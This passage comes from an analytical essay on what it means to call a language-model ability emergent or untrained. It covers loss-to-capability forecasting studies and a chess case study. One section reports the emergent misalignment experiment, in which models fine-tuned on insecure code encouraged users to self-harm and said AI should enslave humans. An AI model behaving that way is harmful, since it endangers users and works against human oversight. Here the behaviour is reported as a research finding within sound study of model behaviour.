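Whether such an ability is untrained depends on how much has to be missing from the training text. Those models were not trained on the construction if only examples of it count, but they were if any text from which a model could infer it counts. The same is true of the longer problems about context B, which the model never saw solved but whose component steps it had practised thousands of times. The shortcuts in the letter puzzles differ because reinforcement learning rewarded the solutions that used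 them. Although no text contained these shortcuts as single steps, the model was trained for them in the objective-level sense.

Researchers could also remove the indirect evidence, as Misra and Mahowald did in part, but each round of removal makes the model worse at the task. Removing everything that helped would probably remove the ability too. This makes it nearly impossible for any learned ability to pass Rogers and Luccioni's strictest test, which requires that nothing in the text could have been the basis for the ability. To make a claim that can succeed, researchers have to name what was missing, such as worked examples, particular words or long solutions, and show that the model could do the task without it.

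## What each meaning of the claim allows one to predict

Even a true and precisely worded emergence claim is useful only if it could have been false and if learning that it is true changes what the reader expects, either of the same model on other tasks or of the next model. For example, the claim that Google started training PaLM on a Tuesday could easily be false, but learning that it is true would not change what anyone expects of PaLM.

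Information theory provides a measure for the first condition. If a reader gives a claim probability p, learning that it is true provides −log₂ p bits of information. Suppose that 99 of every 100 abilities people ask about lower the loss somewhere. Then "the model was trained for this", in the objective-level sense, provides about 0.014 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The opposite claim, that the ability lowers the loss nowhere, would provide about 6.6 bits if it were true, but it is false for the abilities that emergence claims are usually about.

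The objective-level view may still be informative because of the theory behind it, which is that abilities come from lowering the loss. If that is right, someone who knows a model's loss should be able to predict something about what the model can do.

### Forecasting abilities from the loss

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, an early test, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied six models from OPT, Meta's family of open models. The six had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. For copies of each model saved during training, the researchers compared perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on held-out text with average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from the large BIG-Bench collection.

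The curves for the different sizes largely coincided, so a small model and a large one did about equally well at the same perplexity. But with equal computation, the smaller models generally did better, and with an equal number of training tokens, the larger ones did.

Xia and colleagues also looked separately at six tasks on which larger models seemed to improve suddenly. Accuracy on these tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below about 8, a loss of about 2.1 nats. Someone could have used this threshold to forecast a new OPT model's scores from its loss, but only after an earlier model had crossed it. Scores on single tasks also fluctuated much more than the average, and the researchers thought it was still difficult to predict how performance on a particular task would change.

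Later work supports the result for averages. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and all of them fell on a single curve relating loss to task performance. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the relation also holds when the architecture or tokenizer changes, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Loss therefore predicts abilities only for someone who already knows the pretraining data or can hold it fixed.

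Pretraining loss is also less closely related to scores after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) trained models further on reasoning tasks and found that models with similar pretraining losses sometimes had different scores. In some cases, the model with the lower loss did worse.

### One ability at a time

An average over 74 tasks is little help in predicting whether the next model will be able to write exploits. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

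*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to how researchers score multiple-choice tests. The loss on the right answer depends only on the probability of that answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2 nats, but the smaller model picks the right answer and the larger one picks the wrong option.

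The effect is large in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for about 90% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation. When they measured only the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, this was true of about 40% of the questions. The correlations for accuracy were weaker still. Forecasting a score therefore requires forecasting how much probability the model will give to the wrong answers, which the average loss does not show.

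It is possible to leave the loss out altogether. In December 2025, a team at Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted benchmark scores directly to training computation with the equation

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a model scores 20% and one with ten times the computation scores 40%, the equation predicts 59% for the next tenfold increase and 74% for the one after.

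Krajewski and colleagues fitted the equation to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They argue that predicting the loss first and then using it to predict the score is less accurate, because the errors of the two steps compound.

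Loss is still relevant, since with one training recipe, computation largely determines it and the two carry much the same information. A more serious limit is that the team fitted the equation only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. It therefore predicts how fast an ability will improve once a model has some of it, but not when a model will first acquire it. Somebody also has to think of the ability beforehand and build a test for it.

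### What OpenAI's losses did not foretell

OpenAI's published loss figures show how much such forecasts leave out. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, who commented on the figures that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. No one can prove a claim that broad, but it is a fair challenge to the objective-level view. If Pachocki associates a loss with strong mathematics after a model has reached that loss and done the mathematics, he is reporting an observation rather than making a forecast.

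Pachocki also forecasts further "transformative capabilities" as losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The forecast gives a range of losses but doesn't specify the capabilities. A company could find something transformative in almost any new model, so the forecast is hard to disprove.

The loss would also have misled a forecaster who used it alone to judge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But in that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length.

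Since early 2026, the error seems to have gone the other way. The loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before, but two indexes of general ability, one of them the Epoch Capabilities Index, have stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR published the hypothesis in a note that it says had less review than its usual research.

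In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) estimated how much progress the loss does not measure. The study covered 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model its developers started from, using text newer than any of the models and correcting for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the loss and the release date.

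Together, the two numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. For models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. The first rate is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%, so someone who could see only the losses would have missed roughly half of the progress. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on web text instead of code.

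The release date in this calculation stands for everything that improved without lowering the loss. Most of that improvement probably came from better reinforcement learning, but some developers may also have chosen pretraining text that resembles the benchmarks. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading commercial models, but it fits what happened at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

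Knowing a model's loss helps one predict how good the model will be overall, particularly if one also knows the losses and scores of similar models trained on the same text. It gives little basis for predicting that one model will be able to play chess and another will not.

### What the training text allows one to predict

A data-level claim can name a particular ability, and it can be false, as Pichai's statement about PaLM's Bengali was. Briakou and colleagues could show that it was false because training data can be searched.

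The meaning of the claim also changes what one should expect on similar tasks. Suppose a model decodes messages with a shift of 3. If its training text was full of such messages, its success is little evidence that it can decode a shift of 2, and GPT-4 failed at a shift of 2. If the text explained how such ciphers work but contained no messages with a shift of 3, the model has probably learned to follow the procedure, and one should expect it to decode most other shifts too.

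The claim also helps predict how changes to the training data will affect the next model. If an ability depends on examples in the data, removing them should weaken it, and adding more should strengthen it. If a model acquired the ability without such examples, removing them will not reliably prevent the next model from acquiring it. This matters to developers who hope to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing the obvious documents.

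These forecasts depend on someone defining what would count as an example. They may also become less reliable as models improve, since o1 did nearly as well on the rare acronym tasks as on the common ones.

### Surprise as a measurement

People often support designer-intent claims by saying that the ability came as a surprise, but surprise depends on the observer as well as on the model.

According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, by fitting a power law to the results of smaller models, some with as little as a thousandth of the computation. On some BIG-Bench tasks, by contrast, even the results of a model half the size did not help predict the larger model's. This difference does not necessarily mean that programming is a predictable ability and that the abilities tested by those BIG-Bench tasks are unpredictable.

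Rogers and Luccioni point out that OpenAI knew in advance which test it wanted to predict and had worked specifically on making its models scale predictably, whereas nobody had planned the BIG-Bench comparison that way. GPT-4's programming ability was unsurprising at least partly because people had prepared to forecast it, and the same people might have been surprised by its performance on a task they had not chosen. Krakauer and colleagues also object to calling an ability emergent on the grounds that a human observer did not expect it, and ask what "cannot be predicted" is supposed to mean.

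Researchers can at least measure surprise properly by asking people to predict a result before they know it. A team including Jan Betley and Owain Evans did this with a 2025 experiment on what they called emergent misalignment. The team further trained finished models on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as insecure computer code, and the models then behaved badly in general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the models encouraging users to harm themselves and stating that AI should enslave humans, behavior that has little to do with writing bad code.

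In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Evans said that the team had asked people to predict the outcome without telling them that the result was surprising, and that the people asked did not expect it. Evans also knew of no theory that would have predicted it.

Asking people beforehand avoids hindsight bias, where they remember having half expected whatever happened. But Evans described it as "a little survey", and the wording of the question matters. People rarely give a high probability to any one strange outcome, so they can fail to expect this one without being confident that it would not happen. A stronger design would mix the real result with invented ones that sound equally strange and ask respondents how probable each is. If they rated the real result no higher than the invented ones, they had no idea which way the experiment would go.

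The finding is a reason to expect that narrow harmful training will make other models broadly misaligned too. The researchers' surprise doesn't strengthen that expectation, because the models would have behaved the same way if everyone had predicted it. But a safety assessor needs to know how far to trust the same researchers when they say that some other narrow training is harmless, and their surprise is evidence about that. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* treats the survey as a sign of how poorly people understand what such training does.

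A developer's statement is more useful for predicting the next model when it describes the training the developer built. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview, for example, implies that other companies' models will become good at writing exploits as they improve in general, even if those companies never try to teach that skill. If Anthropic had instead built thousands of practice attacks for training, another company could perhaps avoid the ability by not doing the same. Those companies' later models can show which forecast is right, but a statement that Anthropic did not expect the ability would support neither.

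### A model that played chess

In September 2023, people outside OpenAI found that one of its models, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played good chess. The model continues a text instead of holding a conversation, so they gave it the record of an unfinished game and let it write the next move. This surprised many people because ChatGPT, which also used a GPT-3.5 model, often made illegal moves.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI published in December 2023, examines whether a strong model can learn from the answers of a weaker one. One of its tests used chess puzzles, and the paper notes that GPT-4's pretraining text included chess games, written as lists of moves. OpenAI had included only games by players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher. These players were fairly strong, since by the usual Elo formula a player rated 1800 should score about 85% against one rated 1500.

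The statement is about GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct six months after GPT-4. It is a reasonable guess that the two models learned from similar games, but only a guess, so the table lists them separately.

| Was the model trained for chess? | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | What the answer predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-level sense | Yes, since understanding chess makes the documented games easier to predict | Almost certainly, since the web contains many game records (inferred) | Some knowledge of chess in nearly every large model, but not how much |
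| Data-level sense | Yes, on games by players rated 1800 or higher (documented) | Probably, on similar games (inferred) | Good play when the prompt looks like a game record, and weaker play from models trained without such games |
| Designer-intent sense | OpenAI chose games by rating (documented), but its reason is unknown | Unknown | Little, until one knows the reason |

The objective-level answer is the same for a model that plays chess well and one that makes illegal moves, if both were trained on some chess. So it would not have helped anyone predict which of OpenAI's models could play.

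The data-level answer would have helped a good deal with prediction. Two of the small chess models in *Transcendence* played better than everyone whose games they were trained on. If a much larger model was trained only on games by players rated 1800 or higher, imitating them well would produce good chess, so poor play would need an explanation.

Still, if ChatGPT and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct started from the same pretrained model, which is again a guess, they were trained on the same games, and something else made ChatGPT play so much worse. The most likely causes are the later training that made ChatGPT conversational and the form of the prompt, because a chat about chess looks much less like the recorded games than a bare list of moves does. Older models had a similar problem with multiple-choice questions, which they answered badly until they had practised the format. A prediction based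 on the training text therefore also has to specify how the model will be prompted.

The rating filter shows that someone at OpenAI knew the games were in the data and preferred good ones. That person may have wanted a model that plays chess, hoped that careful games would improve the model's reasoning, or just wanted to keep out poor data. Only in the first case was the model trained for chess in the designer-intent sense. Whatever the reason, whoever built the filter had less cause than outsiders to be surprised if a model trained on those games played well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that its models' performance on the puzzles without further training was a strong baseline because pretraining had included chess games.

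Much of the surprise about GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may therefore have come from people not knowing what was in its training text. OpenAI could settle that by saying whether the filtered games were included. If they were not, the model's skill at chess would be much harder to explain, and one would have to expect other models to learn such games from whatever records are scattered around the web.
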